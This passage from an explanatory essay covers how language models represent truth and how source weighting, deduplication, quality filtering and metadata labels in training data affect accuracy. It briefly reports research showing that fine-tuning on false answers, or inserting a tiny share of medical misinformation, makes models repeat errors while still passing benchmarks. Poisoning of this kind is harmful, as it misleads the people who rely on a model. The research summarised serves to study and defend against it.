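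They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on false answers reduced the share to 10%. The training and test questions cover unrelated facts, so the model couldn't have learned the test answers from the training. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't produce the improvement, and using 20% of the TruthfulQA data worked as well as using 80%. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly selected a way of answering that the model already had.

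But that way of answering may be specific to TruthfulQA, where, as Joshi and colleagues note, "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%. So the evidence that a few examples can make a model generally less truthful is stronger than the evidence that they can make it more truthful.

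Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by invented speakers so that they could control what the speakers had in common. Each equation names its speaker, then gives two numbers, an operator and a result. Every operator has two meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a truthful speaker given 3 and 2 writes 5 as the result, while an untruthful speaker writes 1.

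In one version of the data, speakers A and B use the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and speakers C and D use it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each speaker is truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of speakers is generally truthful. The researchers trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the model would complete an equation truthfully, then tested it on the other half. The probe worked better when the data included a truthful group. The researchers also added new speakers whom the model had seen using only some of the operators. When the data included a truthful group, the model gave more probability to the true result on the remaining operators if the speaker had been more truthful on the others. Without a truthful group, the results varied widely.

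Because the operators' true meanings were chosen at random, the labels "true" and "false" could be swapped on every operator without changing the training text, and C and D would then be the truthful speakers. The model would still learn to group A with B and C with D, which is useful for prediction, but nothing in its text made one group right. As with Krestnikov's single false rule, speakers who share a consistent set of errors could form a persona just as well as truthful ones.

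A model can learn to separate true statements from false ones even when speakers have no names or recognisable style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a very small model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Only much later did it learn to separate true from false along a direction in its internal representations, which lowered its prediction loss.

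Suppose that half of all documents are reliable, with 90% of their statements true, and the other half are unreliable, with 30% true. The first statement in a document then has a 60% chance of being true. After two true statements, the document has a 90% chance of being reliable (0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.09)), and the next statement has an 84% chance of being true. After two false statements, the next has about a 31% chance of being true. A model can make these adjustments only if it can distinguish the earlier true statements from the false ones, so a truth signal helps it predict falsehoods as well as truths.

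### True, false and neither

Early probes had to classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this can't be right for a model that has never encountered the subject. A person with a map can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but the label reflects what that person knows, and the model may have no information either way. They also criticise probes for assuming that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, and that both should be read from the model's activations at the full stop.

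Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Standard probes often labelled the statements about invented things true or false with high confidence, even though the researchers had added a statistical procedure that let the probes abstain. The researchers' own method trains separate probes for true, false and neither, and searches all the tokens of a statement for the signal. It did better than the standard probes on the subjects it was trained on and carried over better to others.

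The directions for true and false were not exact opposites. A measure of how many independent directions they span would be close to 1 if they lay on one line, but it was 1.93 for the new method. A low score for "true" is therefore not the same as a high score for "false", and a single score on one axis cannot distinguish a model that represents a claim as false from one that has no information about it.

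The "neither" signal needs more testing, though. Names like Staakess look strange, so a probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar words. Such a probe would help predict when a model is likely to invent something, but it wouldn't show how the model represents a disputed claim about familiar things. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say researchers should check whether made-up names are a good substitute for real gaps in knowledge.

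More recent work has made probes better at predicting errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, train one probe for each layer and average their scores just before the model starts to answer. This method ranked false cases above true ones better than the other detectors tested in 23 of 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks. Learning a weight for each layer instead of using a plain average changed the results by less than one percentage point, so the useful signal seems to be spread through the network.

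This is progress in detection, but it doesn't decide between the three readings. On three of the benchmarks, the probes learn to classify statements as true or false from the benchmarks' own labels. For TruthfulQA, another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each answer contained an error, and the probe learned to predict that judgement from the question. It could do this partly by recognising the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong. The models tested were also fairly small and old by 2026 standards, and the largest had 32 billion parameters.

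### From representing truth to aiming at it

These experiments are good evidence that language models do more than produce plausible wording. For simple facts, at least, their activations contain a signal that tracks whether a statement is true, even when the more probable sentence is false. It's much less clear that the signal tracks truth when most people, or most experts, are wrong.

Even a perfect truth signal would not mean that a model aims at truth. A novelist who writes an ignorant character needs to know the facts to get the character's mistakes right, and a model can use a truth signal in the same way to continue an unreliable web page. In the experiments with UnifiedQA, the model's activations supported the right answer while it gave the wrong one. Models that state what they don't believe are another example. It would also be odd, on Fisher's definition, to count an answer as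 assessed for truth if the assessment played no part in producing it.

To show that a model has a stable disposition to aim at truth, researchers would need to find that the signal controls what the model says, and that it still does so when other influences favor a false answer. They have partial evidence of such control. Marks and Tegmark changed the labels that a model gave to statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activations for unfinished statements, such as "The city of Riga is in". This changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random one, so the signal affects what a model writes, not only how it labels statements. But these were plain statements with no misleading context, no user to please and no advantage in a false ending.

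Developers could also use a probe to check a model, but they may not know whether it detects truth or what a reliable speaker would say. They can train it only on claims already known to be true or false, and would most like to use it on claims that nobody can check. A probe that detects what a reliable speaker would say would do well on all the known claims. On a question that experts have got wrong, it would classify their mistake as true, and developers would have no correct label to reveal the error.

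## How much can weighting sources improve accuracy in principle?

A developer who knows which sources are reliable can give them more influence, either in the training text or when a system forms an answer. Economists worked out the best way to weight sources for yes-or-no questions long before language models existed. Their result shows the most that weighting can achieve, because it assumes that we already know how reliable each source is.

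### The best weights for independent sources

If several sources answer the same yes-or-no question and make their errors independently, each answer multiplies or divides the odds of yes by a factor that depends on the source's reliability. The odds start at 1 if both answers are equally likely beforehand. A source with reliability *p* is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is true, so its yes multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*) and its no divides them by the same number. A source that is right 90% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 9, and one that is right 60% of the time changes them by a factor of 1.5.

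Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each vote counts

weight = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The rule adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. That side is always the more probable one given the votes, so no other rule can be right more often. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) derived this log-odds rule for group decisions in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right 20% of the time gets a negative weight, because the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time.

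A majority vote can be less accurate than the best source alone. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. A correct majority needs three right answers out of five. If the strong source is right, at least two of the weak ones must also be right, which has a probability of 82.1%. If it is wrong, at least three of them must be right, which has a probability of 47.5%. The majority is therefore right 0.9 × 82.1% + 0.1 × 47.5% = 78.6% of the time.

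The log-odds rule gives the strong source a weight of 2.20 and each weak one 0.41. The four weak sources total 1.62, so they never outvote the strong one, and the rule is right 90% of the time, the same as using the strong source alone. Weighting beats the best single source only if the others can sometimes outvote it. If the four weaker sources were each right 70% of the time, they could outvote the strong one when they all agreed, and the rule would be right 91.7% of the time. But a plain majority vote would then be right 89.0% of the time, so the weights would add less than three points.

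Bad weights can make accuracy lower than using no weights. If someone swaps the weights of the 90% source and one of the 60% sources by mistake, the weak source decides every question and accuracy falls to 60%. Smaller errors do much less harm. Someone who thought the strong source was right only 80% of the time would give it a weight of 1.39. The weak sources would then outvote it only when all four disagreed with it, and accuracy would be 89.0%. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves a more general result of this kind, that weights with random errors can make voting reliable for almost any group of incompetent voters if the weights still depend on competence.

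In practice, somebody has to estimate reliability from a limited number of checks. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula can produce very bad weights. For example, a source that got three out of three questions right would receive an infinite weight. For small samples they analyse a more cautious weight, the success rate minus one half, but it can't make full use of one excellent source. Even with perfect estimates, it would give the 90% source a weight of 0.4 and the four 60% sources 0.1 each, so the four together could tie with it.

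### Why copied sources should count once

The log-odds rule assumes that sources make independent errors, and copying breaks this assumption. Suppose six websites publish the same article, which comes from a source that is right 60% of the time. Treated as independent, they have a combined weight of 2.43, enough to outvote the 90% source. But they are either all right or all wrong, so accuracy drops from 90% to 60%. Counting the article only once restores accuracy to 90%.

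False stories do spread this way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs. But copying can be hard to detect, because websites often don't disclose it and two accurate sites will agree most of the time even if neither copies the other.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, look for shared mistakes instead, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose two sites are each wrong 20% of the time and there are 100 possible wrong answers. If they work independently, they give the same wrong answer to 0.04% of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, that rises to about 16%. A shared mistake is therefore 400 times as likely under copying, while a shared right answer is only 1.2 times as likely. The method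 is much weaker for yes-or-no questions, which have only one possible wrong answer, because a shared mistake is then only about four times as likely under copying.

The method then reduces a possible copier's vote instead of discarding it. Suppose three sites give the same answer, and each pair has a 40% chance that one site copies from the other. If copiers copy 80% of their answers, the first site counts as 1 vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 and the third as 0.68² ≈ 0.46. Together they have 2.14 votes instead of 3.

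Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested source weighting on lists of authors from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote got 71% of the lists right. Weighting bookstores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. The bookstores that others copied most were not especially reliable, and a vote among the ten that seemed to have the most copiers got only 58% right.

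*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) found a similar effect on 38 websites with flight times and gates. Five groups of these sites shared their data, and keeping one site from each group raised the accuracy of a plain vote from 86.4% to 92.7%. This gain didn't require any judgement about which sites were reliable.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Often nobody has an answer key for measuring reliability. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for medical records, where different observers may record different things about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the answers and the observers' error rates together. In its simplest form, the loop works as follows:

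1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each source by how often it agrees with the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to sources with high scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The full method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses, so a source gains less from agreeing with a doubtful answer.

It may seem odd that sources can reveal their own reliability, but agreement does carry information about it. Two independent sources with reliabilities *p* and *q* agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong, so

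agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

which is the same as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

Three sources give three such equations, which is enough to solve for their three reliabilities. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, then (2*p* − 1)² for source A is 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

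But 0.64 also has a negative square root, which makes A right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Both solutions fit the agreement rates perfectly, so we can only choose between them by assuming that the sources are right more often than not. The unsupervised probe of Burns and colleagues has the same limitation.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) used a loop of this kind to score websites by the correctness of their facts. Search engines had traditionally judged quality by signals such as PageRank, which depends on links between pages and mostly measures popularity. The researchers started with 2.8 billion statements that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Each statement had a subject, a property and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).

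The system gives each source a vote of

weight = ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*))

where *A* is the source's estimated accuracy and *n* is the number of possible wrong values. With one wrong value, this is the log-odds rule. In one of the paper's examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give Kenya. Every page has an accuracy of 60%, and there are ten possible wrong values. Each vote counts 2.7, and the probability of USA comes out at 99.5%. If Kenya were the only possible wrong value, the same votes would give USA a probability of only 69%. The system is so confident because it assumes that errors scatter over many values, so that four pages would rarely make the same mistake independently. This assumption fails for popular misconceptions, which people repeat in the same form.

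The program that reads a page can also introduce errors. In the same example, counting every extraction as a vote gives a 12-12 tie, because two poor programs extract "Kenya" from pages that don't state it. The system therefore estimates the programs' reliability separately from the pages'.

The researchers used Knowledge-Based Trust to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They checked ten statements by hand from each of 100 websites that scored above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed mainly because their statements were trivial, such as saying that films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust.

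These results show that the method can find accurate sites that few people link to. They are weaker evidence about low scores, because the researchers didn't check a random sample of low-scoring sites. The system also worked much better when it had some answers to start from. By default, it assumed at first that every source was 80% accurate. When it instead took its starting estimates from Freebase, a large database of facts, the average squared error of its probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Many of the test labels also came from Freebase, so part of this gain may only reflect closer agreement with it. The system didn't discount copied pages, because nobody had managed to run copy detection on billions of pages.

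### Agreement and shared error

Without an answer key, the loop can give the most weight to the least accurate sources if they copy the same material. Suppose source A is independent and right 90% of the time, while B and C both copy an article that is right 60% of the time. B and C always agree, so they win every majority vote in the first round. The loop then gives B and C a score of 100% and A a score of 58%, because A agrees with the article 58% of the time. The next round gives B and C even more weight, so the answers never change. Their accuracy stays at 60%, while the loop's estimate of it is 100%.

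Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this with the flight websites. They tried 15 methods that estimate the reliability of sources, and 11 did worse than a plain vote. The worst got 70.8% of items right, compared with 86.4% for the vote. Groups of inaccurate sites that shared data had dominated the early rounds, so the methods rated them highly and marked down the sites that disagreed. The best method, which also looked for copying, got 94.3% right. When the researchers supplied reliabilities measured against the airlines' own data, all 15 methods beat the vote. They measured these reliabilities on the same flights they used for the test, so the improvement would be somewhat smaller on new flights.

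Sources can also share errors without copying from one another, if they learned from the same material or if one wrong answer is especially plausible. This matters for anyone who asks several language models a question and trusts the majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is evidence that they share errors. The majority's lower score doesn't prove this by itself, because the majority of five independent sources in the earlier example also did worse than the best one.

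*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Better models may therefore add less independent evidence than their accuracy suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this affects people too, so it doesn't easily explain why the models' figure is so much higher.

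### Reliability depends on the subject

Most of these methods give each source a single reliability. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) calls this the source consistency assumption, and it's often wrong. A reference site might be right about 95% of disputed claims in chemistry and 55% of those in history. If it covers both equally, its overall reliability is 75%, which gives it a weight of 1.10 on every question. That is far too low for chemistry, where the best weight would be 2.94, and far too high for history, where it would be 0.20.

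Estimating a source's accuracy separately for each subject takes more data. Dong and colleagues preferred to treat each kind of fact on each page as its own source, but 74% of pages had fewer than five extracted statements. When a source had too few statements to judge, their system could combine them with others from the same website. Li and colleagues tested separate estimates for each kind of information on the flight data. Compared with a single estimate per source, these lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 83.3% on one day but raised average accuracy over a month from 86.6% to 95.6%.

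A source can seem unreliable only because it defines some quantities differently. In the same study's data on share prices, Bloomberg agreed with the answer key 83% of the time, possibly because it calculates some statistics, such as earnings per share, differently. Giving Bloomberg less weight on every figure would also reduce its influence on figures that have only one definition.

### Weights inside a training set

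In a training set, a developer can give a source more weight by counting its documents more than once. Suppose that 20 documents state a fact and 80 state a myth that contradicts it. If each of the 20 counts five times, they have the weight of 100 documents, and the fact's share of the total rises from 20% to 100 ÷ 180 = 56%. In general, if a share *q* of the documents state the fact and each of them counts *w* times,

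new share = *wq* ÷ (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

A weight of 4 would make the fact and the myth equally common, but raising the fact's share to 90% would take a weight of 36.

A model that matches these frequencies now gives the fact a probability of 56%. If it always gives its most probable answer, it switches from the myth to the fact. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, it still states the myth 44% of the time. Real models don't match frequencies exactly, so only experiments can show how large the effect is in practice.

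The weighted share also differs from the probability that a statement is true. Suppose the 90% source says yes and the four 60% sources all say no. The log-odds rule gives yes a probability of 64%. If each source contributes one document, counted in proportion to the source's log-odds weight, yes makes up only 57.5% of the weighted text. Yes is still the more probable answer in this case, but a model that matched the weighted text would be underconfident.

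Removing copies can improve accuracy without anyone having to judge which documents are right. If 61 of the 80 documents with the myth reproduce a single article, counting that article once leaves 20 documents with the myth and 20 with the true account. The same step would reduce accuracy if most of the copies were of the true account.

Giving a source more weight amplifies its errors as much as its facts. On another question, the 20 favoured documents may contain an outdated claim while the other 80 are correct. Counting the 20 five times raises the error's share of the total weight from 20% to 56%, and a model that gives its most probable answer switches from right to wrong.

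Whether the weights help overall therefore depends on which sources are right more often when they disagree. Suppose that on each of 100 disputed questions, 20 favoured documents take one side, 80 others take the other, and one side is right. If the favoured documents are right on 70 questions, weighting raises the number of right answers from 30 to 70, though it also introduces errors on 30 questions that the model would have got right. If they are right on only 40, weighting lowers the number from 60 to 40. To find out which case applies, a developer has to check some of the disputed questions against evidence that doesn't come from the sources themselves. High overall accuracy isn't enough, because it may come mostly from questions on which the sources agree.

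## What does the choice of training sources do to a model's accuracy?

A training set can draw on millions of websites, and developers rarely know how reliable each one is. They choose text by criteria that are easier to check, such as whether a site allows crawlers, whether a page duplicates another, and whether it reads like an encyclopaedia. These criteria may correlate with accuracy, but none measures it.

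### From web crawl to training set

Most pretraining text starts as a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves copies. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, and far more publishers have done so since 2023. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who respects these requests therefore loses a larger share of the reliable news than of the unreliable news.

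Simple rules then discard pages that are in the wrong language or consist mostly of symbols, and another program removes near-identical copies. Removing copies doesn't favor accurate text or any particular style, and it improves accuracy only where people have copied an error more often than the truth.

A quality classifier scores the remaining pages, and the developer discards those with low scores. Finally, the developer sets the mixing proportions, which are the shares of training that go to each kind of source. If Wikipedia makes up 1% of the collected text and the developer wants it to make up 3% of training, each article has to appear in training about three times. At this step a developer could favour sources with a good record for accuracy. But some developers search for the mixture that gives the best test results, which favours accuracy only as far as the tests measure it.

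### What quality classifiers select

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter is a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. A page scores well if its words and short phrases resemble those of the first group.

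The researchers used this filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and with so many articles a large difference would have been obvious. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles from the unreliable ones were probably accurate. That would make a real difference look smaller, but it's unlikely to hide a large one.

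The filter's scores varied with subject and style. Among opinion pieces in American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. Newspapers from schools in wealthier, more urban and more educated areas also scored higher.

Many newer filters select pages for educational value instead of resemblance to Wikipedia. A large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller classifier learns to reproduce the ratings, since running the large model on every page would cost too much. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three such classifiers on 100,000 web pages. They told a language model to rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia without changing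 the information. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. At the common cut-off of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages changed from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier.

A false page is still false after such a rewrite, but it is more likely to enter the training set. The rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, which would justify a higher score, so these classifiers probably measure more than style. Part of the problem is the ratings they learn from. On 100 of the pages, human raters gave scores averaging 0.77 points lower than the large model's, though the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting.

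Quality classifiers reliably raise benchmark scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that this happens because they remove bad text, not because they make the training set resemble the high-quality examples. In some of its experiments, models trained on filtered web text even did better than models trained directly on those examples. Discarding spam and menus leaves a larger share of informative pages in the training data. Most informative pages about ordinary subjects are right, so accuracy on ordinary questions probably rises, but the filter still lets through well-written pages that repeat myths.

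### Removing a source and removing a fact

Researchers can find out what a source contributes by training one model with it and another without it. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, did this with models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They trained one model on FineWeb-Edu, a web collection filtered for educational value. For a second model, they left out every site that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. For a third, they also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4%.

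The three models averaged 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6 on ten tests of general knowledge and common sense. Removing the news publishers didn't lower scores even on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, probably because other sites republish the news. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long identical passage with a New York Times article. Without the sites that barred crawlers, the figure was still 0.267%, so most of the copied text remained.

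The second model was worse than the first at handling false claims written to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that training on newspapers helps models handle such claims, but they had also removed many scientific and medical sites, which could also explain the result. Accuracy on questions about details from New York Times articles also fell, from 28.9% to 27.5%.

Medical sources may be harder to replace than news. When the researchers added the excluded medical sites at the end of a much longer training run, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on claims about health and science. The evidence is weak, because the same addition to a short run gave no clear gain. The models were also small, and larger ones might learn more from the excluded sites.

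The effect is clearer when researchers remove the evidence for a particular fact wherever it occurs. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) did this with the Persian text used to train a model that had already learned many facts from English. Removing the passages with evidence about the test facts, which made up 8.50% of the Persian tokens, lowered the model's accuracy in Persian. Removing a random 7.79% while leaving the evidence in place hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the drop came from losing the evidence rather than from training on less text.

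*Rewriting History* (2025) also found that adding documents about a fact helps a model learn it, and that removing them makes the model less likely to learn it. But some models failed to learn a fact despite the extra documents, and others learned it even after the removal, perhaps because the search for relevant documents had missed some.

Repeating a source therefore helps only if it contains the fact in question. In the Persian experiments, accuracy even fell when the training text repeated neutral sentences about the subjects of the questions. One possible reason is that the model formed a shallow representation of each subject in Persian, which weakened what it had learned in English. Another is that it memorised the repeated sentences.

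These results suggest that excluding unreliable sites may not improve accuracy much. Removing the New York Times did little harm because other sites repeat its facts. Removing the site that started a popular myth would probably not help much, because other sites repeat the myth too.

### Useless text and a label that helps

Even text that contradicts nothing can make a model less accurate, because it competes with useful text for the model's storage. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured this effect with biographies of invented people, which included facts such as their birth date, university and employer. The paper estimated that a model stored about 2 bits of this information per parameter if training presented each fact 1,000 times in varying words, and about 1 bit if it presented each fact 100 times.

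They then added seven tokens of junk for every useful token. The junk was drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of which never appeared during training. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored up to 20 times less of the useful information. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would be a drop from about 100 million bits to about 5 million. Even with 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, the model trained with junk stored 1.3 times less than it had after 100 exposures without junk.

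When the junk was highly repetitive, with extra biographies covering the same 1,000 people again and again, the model stored as much useful information as it had without them. Repetitive text still takes up training time, but it doesn't seem to use much of the model's storage capacity.

Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography undid most of the damage from the varied junk, shrinking the loss from 20-fold to twofold. With 300 exposures, the loss disappeared. The researchers compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model wasn't told what the token meant, but the facts that followed it recurred often, so memorising them improved its predictions more than memorising the junk facts, which rarely recurred.

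In this experiment, the model learned which text repeated its facts. The result is often relevant to discussions of unreliable data, but the junk text was not false and never contradicted the useful biographies. A label would presumably also help a model learn false claims if a site repeated the same ones often enough.

### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the idea on real web text. Their method, MeCo, works as follows:

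1. For the first 90% of training, put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document.
2. Calculate the prediction loss only on the document, so the model uses the name but doesn't learn to predict it.
3. For the last 10%, train on documents without names, so the model also works when a user gives it none.

MeCo is a training method that shows a model the web address of each document during most of its training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten tests with MeCo and 55.7 without it. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. The score on a set of elementary science questions rose from 46.0 to 51.2, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 36.1 to 36.3.

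On TruthfulQA, which asks questions about popular misconceptions, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. This is weak evidence of greater truthfulness, because the researchers trained each model only once, and training on 80 billion extra tokens without any names also raised the score, to 37.8.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each website's name with a random string, so that en.wikipedia.org might become 7dsjuj3a-olp0. The average score was again 56.7, so the labels evidently worked as long as they showed which documents belonged together. With labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", the average was lower, at 56.2.

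Grouping by source therefore seems to matter more than the reputation attached to a name. But the model could still have learned something about each source's quality, because it could infer what a site is like from thousands of documents labelled with the same random string. The researchers consider this possible, but they also suggest that the labels may help a model organise its text without giving it any information about quality.

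Labels can also change a trained model's answers. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the MeCo model got 54.7% right when the questions had no web address in front of them. It scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model's knowledge was the same each time, so the difference came from the kind of page it was continuing.

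Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared different document labels on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training instead of saving the unlabelled ones for the end. The labels included full web addresses, quality scores from an educational classifier, and topic labels that placed each document in one of 24 subjects and one of 24 formats. The table gives average scores on nine tests, all run without labels.

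| Label during training | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Only the web address helped, and only when the prompt included worked examples. With those examples, a model trained on 60 billion labelled tokens matched one trained on 100 billion unlabelled tokens. MeCo gave no gain here, possibly because the researchers used different data, models and test software.

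The quality score comes closest to a judgement of a document's merit, but it didn't help, and adding it to the address cancelled the address's benefit. This may be because the researchers used FineWeb-Edu, whose creators had already removed low-scoring pages, so the remaining scores gave the model little information. The topic result also differs from that of Gao and colleagues, who reached 56.6 with a short topic that a language model wrote for each document. Those topics are much more specific than the 24 subjects and 24 formats, and the weak result for address endings also suggests that coarse labels help less.

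These experiments suggest that adding labels is an easy way to help a model learn more from the same text. They don't test whether a model trained with labels gives the more reliable source's answer when two sources disagree.

### How little false text it takes

In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber and colleagues replaced about one in every 100,000 training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard medical benchmarks.

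A small share of the training data can affect accuracy because what a model learns about a subject depends mainly on the text about that subject, not on the whole training set. Suppose that 50 documents in a set of a billion correctly describe a certain drug interaction. Adding 60 that deny it would leave the correct documents in the minority. A quality classifier might accept all 60 if they read like textbook pages, and a benchmark is unlikely to reveal the problem unless it includes a question about that interaction.

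### Rewriting the corpus

A filter keeps or discards a whole document, so it can't correct a good article that contains one wrong date. In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed correcting the text itself. He said that his company xAI would use its language model, Grok, to rewrite the entire body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data take in far too much garbage, and he has often said that he wants an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible.

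Musk is right that models learn falsehoods from uncorrected text, as the early TruthfulQA results showed. Rewriting could also do more than filtering, since it could update old figures or add missing context. Grok would have to judge what is true, and it learned much of what it knows from the uncorrected text, but it can also look up evidence, redo calculations and compare accounts. If its judgement is more accurate than the average document, rewriting will make the average document more accurate.

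But the remaining errors would be harder to find. Suppose the original documents are right 80% of the time, with scattered errors, and Grok answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. If Grok rewrites every document to match its answers, the share of true statements rises from 80% to 95%. On the other 50 questions, every document now contains the same error, and none is left to contradict it. The documents are also no longer independent sources, since they all repeat Grok's answers. In Krestnikov's experiments, models learned consistent errors like these as readily as the truth.

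Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that Grok writes, offers some evidence about the rewriting half of the plan. Musk launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers too liberal, and said it would be more complete and more balanced. Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, as Wikipedia's licence allows, and added material from elsewhere on the web. Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

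Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair, 2026). Wikipedia's article about him has about 700 words and no errors. Grokipedia had borrowed heavily from that article, so in this case the rewriting introduced errors. Grok seemed to have made up only seven of the 32 details entirely, by Adair's count.

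A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002. Many of its details are true of one man or the other, so this kind of error is hard to catch by checking details one at a time.

One person's check of his own biography can't give an error rate for the whole site. Adair cites other checks that found mistakes, conspiracy theories, low-credibility sources and, in some cases, a right-leaning slant. He credits Grok with finding details on obscure websites, adding context that Wikipedia often lacks, and balancing articles that need it. He notes that Grokipedia stopped updating in spring 2026 and resumed only in late September, and that many of its articles are out of date.

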